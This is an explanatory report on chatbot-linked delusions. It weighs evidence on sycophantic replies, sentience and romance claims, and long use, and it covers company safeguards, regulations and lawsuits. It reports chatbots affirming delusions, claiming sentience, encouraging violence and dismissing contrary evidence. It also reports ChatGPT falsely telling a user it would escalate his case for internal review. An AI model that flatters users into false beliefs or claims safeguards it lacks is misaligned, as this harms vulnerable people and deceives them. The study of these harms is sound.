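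On average, users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Both figures are averages of the 19 individual rates, so the heaviest user, who accounts for 31% of all messages, doesn't dominate them. Nine of the logs involve new pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involve a sentient AI. One user, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it. Another believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and died by suicide while writing to the chatbot.

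An early version of the paper puts sycophancy at more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. The summary that Moore and colleagues published with the conference version gives the lower figure. The early version also reports romantic interest from all 19 users in one passage and from 15 in another. Both counts can be right, because all 19 logs contain at least one romantic message, while 15 users wrote at least five.

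### How reliable are the counts?

To check the software, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was .566 between the software and the majority of human readers, and .613 among the readers, so people also found these judgements difficult.

The software said yes too often. Half of the 560 messages were a random sample, and in those it said yes 49 times, compared with 25 for the human majority. Some codes were much worse than others:

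| Code | Software said yes | Most readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims to be sentient | 14 | 13 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 12 | 11 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 12 | 9 |
| User endorses a delusion | 12 | 8 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the chat | 13 | 4 |
| Chatbot encourages violence | 10 | 3 |

The figures on sentience and romance are therefore fairly solid. The finding that chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages is more doubtful. The published summary says chatbots encouraged violence in a third of the cases where users expressed violent thoughts, but one passage in the early version gives 17%. Even the lower figure could be too high if readers would reject most of the messages counted as encouragement.

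The choice of users limits the study more than the coding of messages does. Everyone in it had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of messages, but they might do the same for heavy users who stay well. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the people who became deluded received unusual replies or reacted unusually to ordinary ones.

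The logs may also make the chatbots look more agreeable than they were. ChatGPT lets people ask for a new reply if they dislike the first, and the researchers followed only one branch of each conversation. If a user rejected two cautious replies and kept the third, only the third would appear in the analysis.

### Does romance prolong conversations?

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, they went on more than one and a half times as long. Such messages may keep people talking, but this pattern alone doesn't prove that they do.

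The calculation can't show this. Moore and colleagues predicted how many messages remained in a conversation from whether the current message carried a code, and adjusted for how far through the conversation it came. They measured that position as a fraction, so for a message at fraction f of a conversation with N messages,

messages remaining = N × (1 − f).

If two messages both come halfway through their conversations, the one with more messages after it is from the longer conversation. The result therefore means only that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations.

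Suppose that a chatbot becomes romantic with everyone after 100 messages, and that this doesn't affect how long anyone stays. A conversation of 40 messages will contain no romance, while one of 400 will contain a lot. At the halfway point, the first has 20 messages left and the second has 200, so romance will seem to make the rest of the conversation ten times as long. The figures would look the same if romance did prolong use, but in this example long use led to the romance.

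Differences between users could produce the same pattern, because the calculation doesn't compare each person only with themselves. For example, someone in love may write for hours, while someone with a theory of physics may ask short questions. Moore and colleagues accept that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement".

A better analysis would compare conversations by the same user that had reached message 100, looking at those in which the chatbot then became romantic and those in which it didn't. Even so, a user who was growing more attached might both prompt the romantic replies and stay longer. Only an experiment that randomly varied the replies could rule this out.

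In the logs, chatbots seem to follow the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds. But part of that difference comes from the subject, because the usual odds are based on all the conversations, including those about physics, where neither side is likely to mention love.

### Which side keeps a delusion going?

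In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used nearly all of the same messages to estimate how much the user and the chatbot influence each other. Their statistical model uses earlier messages that endorsed a delusion to predict whether the next one will. Each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. The table shows the estimates for four paths of influence. The last column gives the average combined effect of all earlier delusional messages on the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

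| Path | Strength of one push (log-odds) | Turns until half of it fades | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

When a user expresses a delusion, the chatbot's next reply is much more likely to endorse it, but this effect almost disappears after a few turns. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's own earlier messages have the most influence on its replies. Once the chatbot has told a user that they have a mission, its later replies tend to be consistent with that claim.

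This could explain why one long conversation might be worse than the same number of messages in many short ones. A new conversation with no memory of the old ones contains none of the chatbot's earlier claims. One of the 19 users got around this by pasting a ritual message, which described the chatbot's supposed personality, into one new conversation after another.

Mehta and colleagues also tested a simpler model, in which the user influences the chatbot but the chatbot does not influence the user. It fitted significantly worse, which counts against the idea that the chatbot only echoes a delusion that would have developed anyway. However, with 390,000 messages, even a tiny influence would be statistically significant, and including the chatbot's influence improved the log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, by only about 1%.

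The analysis shows that one side's messages help to predict the other's, but not that they cause them. For example, if a user brings up an article about conscious machines, both sides may discuss it for fifty messages without either changing the other's views. The coding could also make one side appear to influence the other when it didn't. The software used the three previous messages as context when it classified a new one, so a delusional message may have led it to classify an ambiguous reply as delusional too. Mehta and colleagues say that their method can't establish causation and that the experiment that could would be unethical.

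### Do replies change as a conversation gets longer?

If long use makes a chatbot more agreeable, part of the resulting harm comes from what the chatbot says. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes SYCON-Bench, a test in which users keep pressing a model to change its position. Models often did so, typically within a handful of turns. A user who argues with a cautious reply may therefore get a more agreeable one within minutes, long before lost sleep or isolation could have an effect.

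Chatbots can also store a profile of the user and apply it in later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that some models agreed with users more when they had such a profile, but that information about the user did not make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic. Long use therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more flattery, and the effect seems to depend on how a company has trained the model.

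### What users remember

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks, such as creative work, and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. Participants commonly developed a complicated project or theory with a chatbot that praised it strongly and came to seem like an "intellectual authority". Several came to believe that the chatbot was alive, and some unintentionally grew romantically attached to it. Some then acted on the conversations by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents.

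If the interviewees remember correctly, delusions did not lead most of them to start using the chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a similar path from everyday to personal use, but think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to heavy use, which then makes the illness worse. Interviewees might not have noticed the first signs of illness, or might prefer an account that begins with an innocent question about work.

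The interviews also don't independently confirm the chat logs, because many of the same people took part in both studies. Yang and colleagues list sleep deprivation, lost money and strained relationships among the disruptions people went through, but the interviews don't show whether the sleep loss began before or after the strange beliefs.

Fourteen of the 19 users supplied more than one conversation. For 12 of those 14, the longest conversation came in the first half of the series, so conversations don't seem to have kept getting longer. But many logs are incomplete, and users might have had more conversations per day later on, even if each was shorter.

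Long hours with a chatbot sometimes do more harm than any false belief. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes cases that resemble mania, in which a person works with a chatbot on a project that feels hugely important and neglects food, sleep and other people. The project isn't always clearly delusional. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that most accounts of sycophancy look mainly at how it strengthens particular beliefs. Harm could depend on both praise and long use, even if the praise doesn't make someone believe anything false. For example, praise for a project could keep a person working until dawn, and the lost sleep could then bring on mania.

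### The amplification spiral

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, the psychiatrists who compared chatbots with websites and social media feeds, call their own account of the combination an "amplification spiral". Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, describes the three features of chatbots that it involves. Take a man who writes that he has been getting "signals" from the street lights:

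1. In linguistic alignment, the chatbot picks up his way of speaking and writes about signals too. People use the same kind of mirroring to build rapport, so he may start to trust the chatbot.
2. In personalised generation, the reply draws on details he has supplied, such as his street and his late father's job as an electrician. It seems to come from someone who understands his situation.
3. Because of sycophancy, the reply doesn't contradict him.

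He comes back with a more elaborate idea, and the process repeats. Long use matters because every message gives the chatbot more of his words and personal details to use. The psychiatrists present this as a hypothesis. They say no case has yet established that a chatbot caused the illness, according to Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create ‘Amplification Spiral’ that Could Trigger ‘AI Psychosis’*.

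In the short experiments on ordinary opinions, two of the three features had little effect. Giving a model personal details about people made it hardly more persuasive, and a warm, human-like style made people feel no more in the right than a machine-like one did. Sycophancy could cause nearly all of the effect, or mirroring and personal details could become powerful only after weeks of use, or only in someone who is already suspicious.

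Researchers could test the spiral by removing any one of the three features. If the features multiply each other's effects, this should prevent most of the harm. A chatbot that shared the man's vocabulary and remembered his father, but doubted that street lights send signals, should then be fairly safe. If the effects add up instead, that chatbot should still do a good part of the harm.

### Folie à deux with a machine

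In folie à deux, one person takes on another's delusion, and the person who was ill first is called the primary partner. Psychiatrists have long known about the condition, and Mehta and colleagues cite a 1942 review of 103 cases.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to chatbots. A user expresses a suspicion and the chatbot's reply supports it. The user becomes surer and says so, and the chatbot bases its next reply partly on that stronger statement. The researchers call this bidirectional belief amplification. When they write of a chatbot's "beliefs", they mean only that it can play the part of someone who has them.

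The analogy fits the exchange itself well, because in both cases two sides confirm each other's statements and nobody else is there to object. It also explains why a user may feel that an independent witness has confirmed their idea, when the chatbot has only restated it in better prose.

The comparison works less well for the partner. A human partner can hold on to a delusion for years and has to live with its consequences. Chatbots tend to abandon a position too readily when someone challenges it, and a user who dislikes the replies can change the instructions or start again. This tendency can still be consistent with the finding of Mehta and colleagues that chatbots stay consistent with their own delusional messages, because a chatbot that would give way under challenge can repeat itself for hours if the user never challenges it. However, one of the 19 users showed the chatbot articles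 and accounts from other people that contradicted the delusion, and the chatbot dismissed them.

When two people share a delusion, separating them usually cures the one who adopted it, but not the one who was ill first. Someone who brings a delusion to a chatbot is like the person who was ill first, so we shouldn't expect them to get well just by closing the app. Separation should help most when the chatbot supplied the idea and the user accepted it, as may have happened to the user who trusted its mistaken explanation of physics and concluded that they could see into the future.

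To show that the loop was possible, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. Copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both the user and the chatbot. Every conversation began with a worry about not being invited to lunch by colleagues. The researchers varied how paranoid the simulated users were and gave the chatbot one of six manners, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

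Paranoia on each side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. A one-point increase in the user's paranoia rating went with a 0.45-point increase in the chatbot's, and the same increase in the chatbot's rating went with a 0.37-point increase in the user's. The first figure is some evidence about chatbots, but the second mostly reflects how GPT-4o-mini, which played the users, imitates a paranoid person. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking.

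### Longer simulations and the DelusionScore

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) ran longer conversations with simulated users modelled on real people. They chose 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. For comparison, they matched these users with people who wrote in similar ways but posted in forums on topics such as cooking and engineering. They gave a language model five of each person's old posts and had it imitate that person for 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B.

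They measured the results with a DelusionScore. They collected 1,500 posts from each kind of forum and used most of them to train a classifier. A program turns each post into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and the classifier weighs those numbers to produce the score, which estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the post came from the first kind of forum. A message about feeling that the world is fake scores about 0.94, and one about a technical task about 0.07.

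So the score measures how closely a text resembles posts in certain forums. Some of these forums are for people who feel detached from themselves or daydream excessively, neither of which is a delusion. Two people read and labelled 100 of the posts, and they agreed with the forum-based labels 80% of the time.

With simulated users from the first group, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three models, while with the comparison group it stayed level or fell. With GPT-5, the score averaged 0.75 and rose by 0.021 per turn. A steady rise at that rate would run from about 0.40 to 1.10, which is above the maximum, so the score must have risen unevenly, perhaps quickly at first and then hardly at all.

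Language that questioned whether the world is real increased most. The replies often mentioned ideas that fit the user's belief without agreeing outright, for instance that some philosophers have proposed that we live in a simulation. That statement is true, and harmless in most conversations, but it gives support to someone who already suspects that the world is fake.

The researchers then added the DelusionScore of the user's latest message to the chatbot's instructions at each turn and told it to respond accordingly. The score now fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. In one example, a user thinks that a forum's moderators are secretly targeting him. Without the score, the chatbot calls this alarming and asks whether he has noticed other patterns. With the score, it says that it can't confirm what the moderators intend and offers to explain how moderation usually works.

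Whether conversations lasted 20, 34 or 50 turns, delusion-related language increased over the conversation with ordinary replies and decreased with the changed replies. In these simulations, then, the effect of a longer conversation depended on how the chatbot replied. The decrease also shows that the simulated users were not bound to get worse regardless of the replies.

But the same score both guided the replies and measured their success, so a chatbot could do well by steering the conversation towards the vocabulary of the cooking forums. Two people also read 100 conversations and judged whether delusion-related language had decreased. In 88% of cases, their judgement correctly indicated whether the chatbot had received the score, which reduces this concern. The finding is still only about language, and a real person may stop mentioning the moderators to a chatbot that doubts him but still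 believe they are after him.

A simulated user also has no body or life outside the conversation, so it doesn't get tired, lose sleep, lose touch with a friend or decide to stop. Language models tend to continue the pattern of a conversation, so two of them may escalate where a person would get bored. The simulations can test how certain replies combine with more turns, but not how they combine with weeks of late nights.

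### Is the combined effect larger than the sum of its parts?

Two-way influence doesn't guarantee a large combined effect. Suppose a user's belief grows by one unit. The chatbot's support grows by a fraction a of that, and the user's belief by a fraction b of the chatbot's increase. Each exchange then passes on a × b of the previous increase, so the total is

1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …

With invented values for a and b, the total growth in belief would be:

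| Replies | After one exchange | After ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, no loop (ab = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Weak loop (0.5 × 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Strong loop (0.9 × 0.9) | 1.81 | 4.74 |

In the strong loop, the replies add 0.81 in a single exchange, and more exchanges with cautious replies add nothing. The replies and the extra exchanges together add 3.74, so most of the growth comes from combining the two, as in the invented table of cautious and affirming replies at the start of this report. In the weak loop, the replies add 0.25 in the first exchange and 0.08 over the next nine, so a longer conversation makes little difference.

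The loop in the simulations by Dohnány and colleagues was weak. Their two estimates give ab = 0.45 × 0.37 ≈ 0.17, which would multiply an initial suspicion by only 1.2. This calculation leaves out each side's tendency to repeat itself, which would make the total larger. Nobody knows the values for real people, and they probably vary widely.

To measure the combined effect in people, researchers need to observe all four combinations of cautious or affirming replies with brief or long use. The 19 users mostly had affirming replies and long use, which is only one of the four. Mehta and colleagues can show that the user's and the chatbot's messages predict each other, but not how the same people would have fared with a more sceptical chatbot or with only an hour of use a week. Only Shimgekar and colleagues varied both the replies and the length of use, and they did so in simulations without human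 users.

A combined effect is still the most plausible explanation for these cases. Chatbots give in when users press them and then stay consistent with what they have said, so affirming replies are more likely to appear and persist in a long conversation. But this combination can't be the only way people become ill, because Ms A's delusions returned during long conversations with a model that mostly didn't encourage them, and the Danish student became manic while sleeping about eight hours a night.

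## What does the distinction change in the design of assistants?

A company that wants to prevent AI-linked delusions can change what its chatbot writes, how people use it, or both. Which change works depends on what causes the harm. In the invented numbers below, each row starts with 8 cases a year per 100,000 people who get affirming replies in open-ended use.

| Cause of the harm | Cases left with cautious replies | Cases left with shorter use | Cases left with both |
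|---|---|---|---|
| Content alone | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Medium alone | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Content and medium combined | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither (theme only or reverse causation) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the first two rows, the wrong remedy prevents none of the harm. In the third row, either remedy prevents most of it, so a company can start with the one that burdens its users less. The third row is the most plausible, but none of the trials of these remedies described here counted delusions.

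### Changing the replies

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's replies in October 2025. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to make clear that they should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating the model's responses. ChatGPT also began moving sensitive conversations to safer models, which could protect people still using an older, more flattering one. OpenAI estimates that replies below its standard became 65% less common in difficult conversations about mental health.

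In one of OpenAI's examples of the behavior it wants, a user writes, after many earlier messages, that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The assistant acknowledges the fear but states plainly that nothing in the sky can do this. It offers another explanation, that stressed people look for patterns and can feel singled out, and suggests a breathing exercise and a call to a doctor or friend.

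All of that addresses harm from content. But the reply ends with an invitation to keep talking and a question about what frightens the user most. If the user has already been awake for two nights, that ending could help keep them up for a third, even if the reply contains no false statements.

In the persuasion experiments, rebuttals from a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories. This gives some support for cautious replies, but the experiments tested ordinary beliefs rather than delusions. Delusions resist correction, so cautious replies are more likely to help while a belief is still forming.

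A company can also train its chatbot not to claim that it is conscious or in love. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, versions that acted as if they wanted a relationship made people more likely to believe that AI is conscious, so removing that behaviour should help. A notice that the user is talking to a machine is a weaker remedy, because most users already know that. Ms A understood how language models work, and Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was only a program.

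Caution and friendliness can conflict. Anthropic tested whether versions of its chatbot Claude would change course when given older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. The small model Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time, and the larger Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Anthropic halved the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

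OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer in November 2025, weeks after changing how it handled sensitive conversations. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are more reassuring, since a warm style did not make people feel more in the right unless the reply also took their side. A company could therefore keep its chatbot warm while stopping it from siding with users, but that would not be enough if the harm comes from attachment to the chatbot.

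If long use is the cause, better replies would not help a woman with bipolar disorder who stays up three nights working on a sensible programming project. Better replies also did not prevent Ms A's second episode.

### Changing the use

In August 2025, OpenAI announced break reminders for long chats, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025). Users can ignore the reminders and keep chatting.

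If the danger is lost sleep, discouraging chatbot use at night would fit the sleep research better than a session timer. After midnight, for example, the chatbot could answer more slowly or offer to save the conversation until morning, and people who work night shifts could change the hours. A timer would trigger the same reminder for two hours of chat in the afternoon and two hours just before dawn, and someone who takes a short break every hour might never see one.

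The evidence for this is indirect. Studies of insomnia treatment suggest that better sleep helps, but they don't show that a slower chatbot would improve anyone's sleep.

Designers have less reason to restrict voice, which made no difference in the trial by MIT and OpenAI, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. That trial can't justify a limit on hours either, because participants chose how long they used the chatbot. The best evidence for using chatbots less is still the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

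Limiting memory or the length of a conversation would change what a chatbot says as well as how people use it, because its earlier messages influence its later ones. Anthropic describes this problem in its test of old conversations, where the model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, which makes it harder to change direction. A new conversation removes that influence unless the user pastes in the old material.

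Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, adopted a much stricter limit. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, and it capped their chats at two hours a day in the meantime. A ban removes both what the chatbot says and the time spent talking to it, so it should work whichever of them caused the harm. But this ban protects only minors, and half of the Vanderbilt patients whose chatbot use had made them worse were older than 27.

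If what a chatbot says causes the harm, limits on use will not protect people who keep reasonable hours. A night-time limit would probably not have helped the Danish student, who slept normally.

### Replies that depend on the whole conversation

THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI admitted its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones. One planned improvement was for ChatGPT to recognise users who feel invincible after losing sleep. Feeling wonderful and sleeping badly are each common, but together they can be a sign of mania, which a system that checked each message separately could miss.

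OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two ways to use such context. ChatGPT now interprets a request in light of signs of distress earlier in the same conversation. A separate model also writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern.

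OpenAI built both for suicide, self-harm and violence towards others. It did not include delusions, and mentions only biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. Yet the method would suit delusions, which can develop over weeks. Suppose a man asks on Monday whether pi contains messages, mentions on Thursday that he no longer needs sleep, and asks the next week how to get into a government building. With a note of the first two conversations, the chatbot would have good reason to treat the third differently. In simulations by Shimgekar and colleagues, a chatbot that received a running score of the user's language reduced delusional language instead of increasing it.

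Keeping safety summaries conflicts with limiting a chatbot's memory. A chatbot that keeps no memory of past conversations can't build on a delusion from last week, but it can't detect it either. OpenAI keeps the safety summaries separate from the memory that personalises replies, which seems sensible as long as the summaries don't end up personalising replies too.

A chatbot must also not claim safeguards it doesn't have. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. After nearly a month, Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, which it could not do. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag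 ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the company probably had the means to detect the problem.

A company could also respond to warning signs by alerting another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its software and human reviewers detect a risk of self-harm. A version for delusions would bring back someone who can object to a strange idea, but it could also frighten a person who already thinks his family is spying on him.

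If the replies and the hours do harm separately, a system that waits for both signs will act too late.

### Instructions written in advance

Hamilton Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who have had psychosis should prepare for a relapse while they are well. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes their "digital safety plan", which a patient writes with a clinician and gives to the chatbot as standing instructions. The plan lists the themes of the patient's past delusions and the early warning signs in their thinking, mood and behaviour, and permits the chatbot to step in gently if those themes or signs return. It may also include a message from the patient to themselves, for the chatbot to show when they become unsure what is real.

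After her first stay in hospital, Ms A could have written a note for the chatbot saying that if she asks about a surviving version of her brother late at night, after little sleep, she is becoming ill. The chatbot could then check her words and habits for these signs, without having to infer whether she was a novelist or a grieving sister. She would also have agreed beforehand to being interrupted.

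The plan can't help someone who has never been psychotic. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose chatbot use had made them worse, only 11 had a documented history of psychosis, so the plan could have helped at most 39% of them. A person who is relapsing can also delete the instructions or open another company's chatbot. If the company makes the instructions hard to delete, it will sometimes have to overrule what a patient wants now because of what they wrote last year. Doctors face a similar problem with written treatment wishes, but they can examine the patient first.

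### What the laws require

Lawmakers have written rules for companion chatbots, mainly because of suicides and harm to children. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* compares China's rules with American ones. The table sorts the main duties the article describes.

| Law | Duties about replies | Duties about use |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (signed 2025) | Say that it is an AI where a reasonable person might think otherwise; prevent suicide and self-harm content; guard against sexually explicit material | Break reminders every three hours for known minors |
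| New York, S3008C | Refer suicidal users to crisis services; remind users that they are talking to a computer | – |
| China, Interim Measures (in force since 15 July 2026) | No excessive catering to users that makes them dependent; no emotional manipulation; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Break reminder after two hours for everyone; warnings about overdependence; time limits in a mode for minors |

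Both American laws are mostly about content. In January 2027, Oregon and Washington will add laws that also restrict some manipulative tactics towards minors, such as messages in which the chatbot acts hurt at being abandoned. Of the rules in the table, only China's require companies to interrupt adults.

China's ban on catering to users is hard to classify as a rule about either content or the medium. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services* classes the article that contains it as content moderation. But the ban covers flattery only where it leads to dependence or addiction or damages real relationships, so it concerns both the words and the pattern of use, and is close to a rule against their combined effect.

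To comply with the rules, the Chinese companies that run Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, with about 166 million, announced in early July that they would shut down the personas their users had built. They left their general assistants unchanged. The rules exempt work assistants and question-and-answer tools that do not involve sustained emotional interaction.

This may be the wrong place to draw the line for delusions. Many of the recorded cases involve ChatGPT, a general assistant, and several began with ordinary work. A man who spends 300 hours with a chatbot on a theory of pi may have no emotional relationship with it that a regulator would recognise. Just Security points out that a writing assistant can become a confidant, and that the Chinese rules provide no clear way to classify one that does.

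### Output and design in American courts

In the United States, a company sued over its chatbot's words can argue that the First Amendment protects them as speech. This defence has worked for decades in similar suits against other media, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* A product-defect claim avoids the defence if it concerns how the product works rather than the ideas it conveys.

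The main test so far is the case FIRE describes, in which the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the maker of Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. She also said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, though Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* notes that this was her position only at this stage of the case.

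The parties settled in January 2026, so the ruling never became binding on other courts. A Georgia state court had already suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*. But Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the Florida decision as a sign that courts are extending their approach in social media addiction suits, which focuses on design, to chatbots.

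The court's distinction between output and design differs from the one between content harm and medium harm. Under both, a missing age check is a matter of design, and a single reply that praises a plan to stop medication is a matter of content. The two distinctions differ on sycophancy, which does its harm through words and is therefore content harm by the definitions used here. But a plaintiff has good reason to call it a design defect, because the company chose the training rewards that produced it, and did so before the conversation began.

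The company can answer that nobody can find this defect without reading the output. The plaintiff's view seems stronger where the complaint is about a general tendency to agree, since a court could tell a company to reduce it without favouring any opinion, and weaker where the complaint is about one reply. Either way, the plaintiff would have to show that the sycophancy caused the illness, and Ms A's doctors could not separate its effects from those of her lost sleep and her medication.

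The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about its products. Because this charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states may not need to settle whether a chatbot's output is speech. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, and they cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI wanted to make users dependent.

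In its reply, reported in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI mentioned parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Break reminders address harm from the medium. They would be a poor answer to the charge that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, unless long use contributed to that reinforcement.

The suits are at an early stage. Florida sued in June, and Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. Courts in nine states therefore have similar claims before them and could rule differently. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on the same day as the eight states, and their lawyers expect these to join a group of earlier California cases.

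### What the remedies cost

Some people lose company they value. When the Chinese platforms gave ten days' notice that they were ending their personas, users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives or had talked to daily for two years. Just Security also cites research in which brief exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. Morrin and colleagues think a calm, predictable chatbot could help some people with schizophrenia by drawing their attention away from threatening voices. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the opposite about loneliness, but their participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and may have had other people to turn to.

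Blunt disagreement could also backfire. A frightened man who reads that nothing is following him may decide that the chatbot is part of the plot, or move to one that agrees with him. The second risk is real, since many users complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The experiments on ordinary beliefs can't show how common either reaction would be among people with delusions. Clinicians don't fully agree on the right reply either. When OpenAI asked them to judge its models' responses in such conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A chatbot could acknowledge the man's fear and decline to confirm the cause, without arguing about it at length.

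Reminders to take a break are easy to add, but the people who most need them may be the least likely to follow them. Someone who is becoming manic does not feel tired and will think the reminder is meant for other people. A fixed limit on use is harder to ignore, but it restricts many people who were never at risk.

Suppose that a two-hour limit prevented half of all cases. At Alexander's strict estimate of one new case per 100,000 people a year, the company would have to impose it on

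2 × 100,000 = 200,000 users

to prevent one case a year. If only one user in 100 ever reached the limit, and all the cases were among them, it would interrupt 2,000 people for each case it prevented. For a reminder that they can dismiss in a second, this seems a fair price. It is much harder to justify if the chatbot shuts down on a programmer with a deadline, or on a widow who has nobody else to talk to at night.

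Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". That is a good reason to be wary of fixed limits on everyone's hours of use, but a much weaker objection to honest replies. If an adult asks whether he has found a code in share prices, a truthful answer leaves him free to decide what to do and gives him better information than flattery would. Companies can therefore make replies more honest for everybody and reserve firm limits for people who have asked for them or whose conversations already show signs of illness.

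## What should monitoring measure?

A company that wants to reserve firm limits for users who are becoming ill has to find those users among hundreds of millions of people and then check whether the limits helped. The right measure depends on whether the harm comes from what the chatbot says or from the medium itself. The company can't use a count of flattering replies to tell whether someone has stopped sleeping, or hours of use to tell whether the chatbot is flattering them.

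### Words, hours and trends

A company can monitor harm from content with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories. The classifier is often a language model with written instructions, like the one that applied 28 codes to the chat logs of 19 users. The most useful figure is how often the chatbot endorses an unfounded claim after a user has made one. Endorsements as a share of all replies are a less useful measure, because that share would fall whenever more people used the chatbot for cooking and programming, even if the replies to deluded users stayed just as bad.

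A company can monitor harm from the medium using only the time of each message, without reading the messages. The longest gap between a person's messages during the night sets an upper limit on their unbroken sleep. Someone who writes at 1:30, 3:00, 5:15 and 7:00 can't have slept for more than two and a quarter hours at a stretch during that time. Total hours of use wouldn't show this, and would make a programmer who uses a chatbot all day look worse. A night without messages doesn't prove the person slept, since they may have stayed up watching films. Comparing people with their own past habits also makes sense, because a nurse on night shifts may regularly write at four in the morning.

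If content and medium combine to cause harm, the company has to track individual users over time. It would check whether replies become more affirming as a conversation gets longer, and whether the user's claims become more certain afterwards. Averages across users can hide these changes. If half of long conversations become more affirming and half become more cautious by the same amount, the average stays the same.

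Monitoring should also record whether a user's strange claims began before or after their use increased. If the claims usually come first, it becomes more likely that delusions are causing the heavier use, not the reverse. A simple count of users with delusions about AI would rise with news coverage of AI, even if chatbots harmed nobody.

### Why a filter for single messages can miss a harmful conversation

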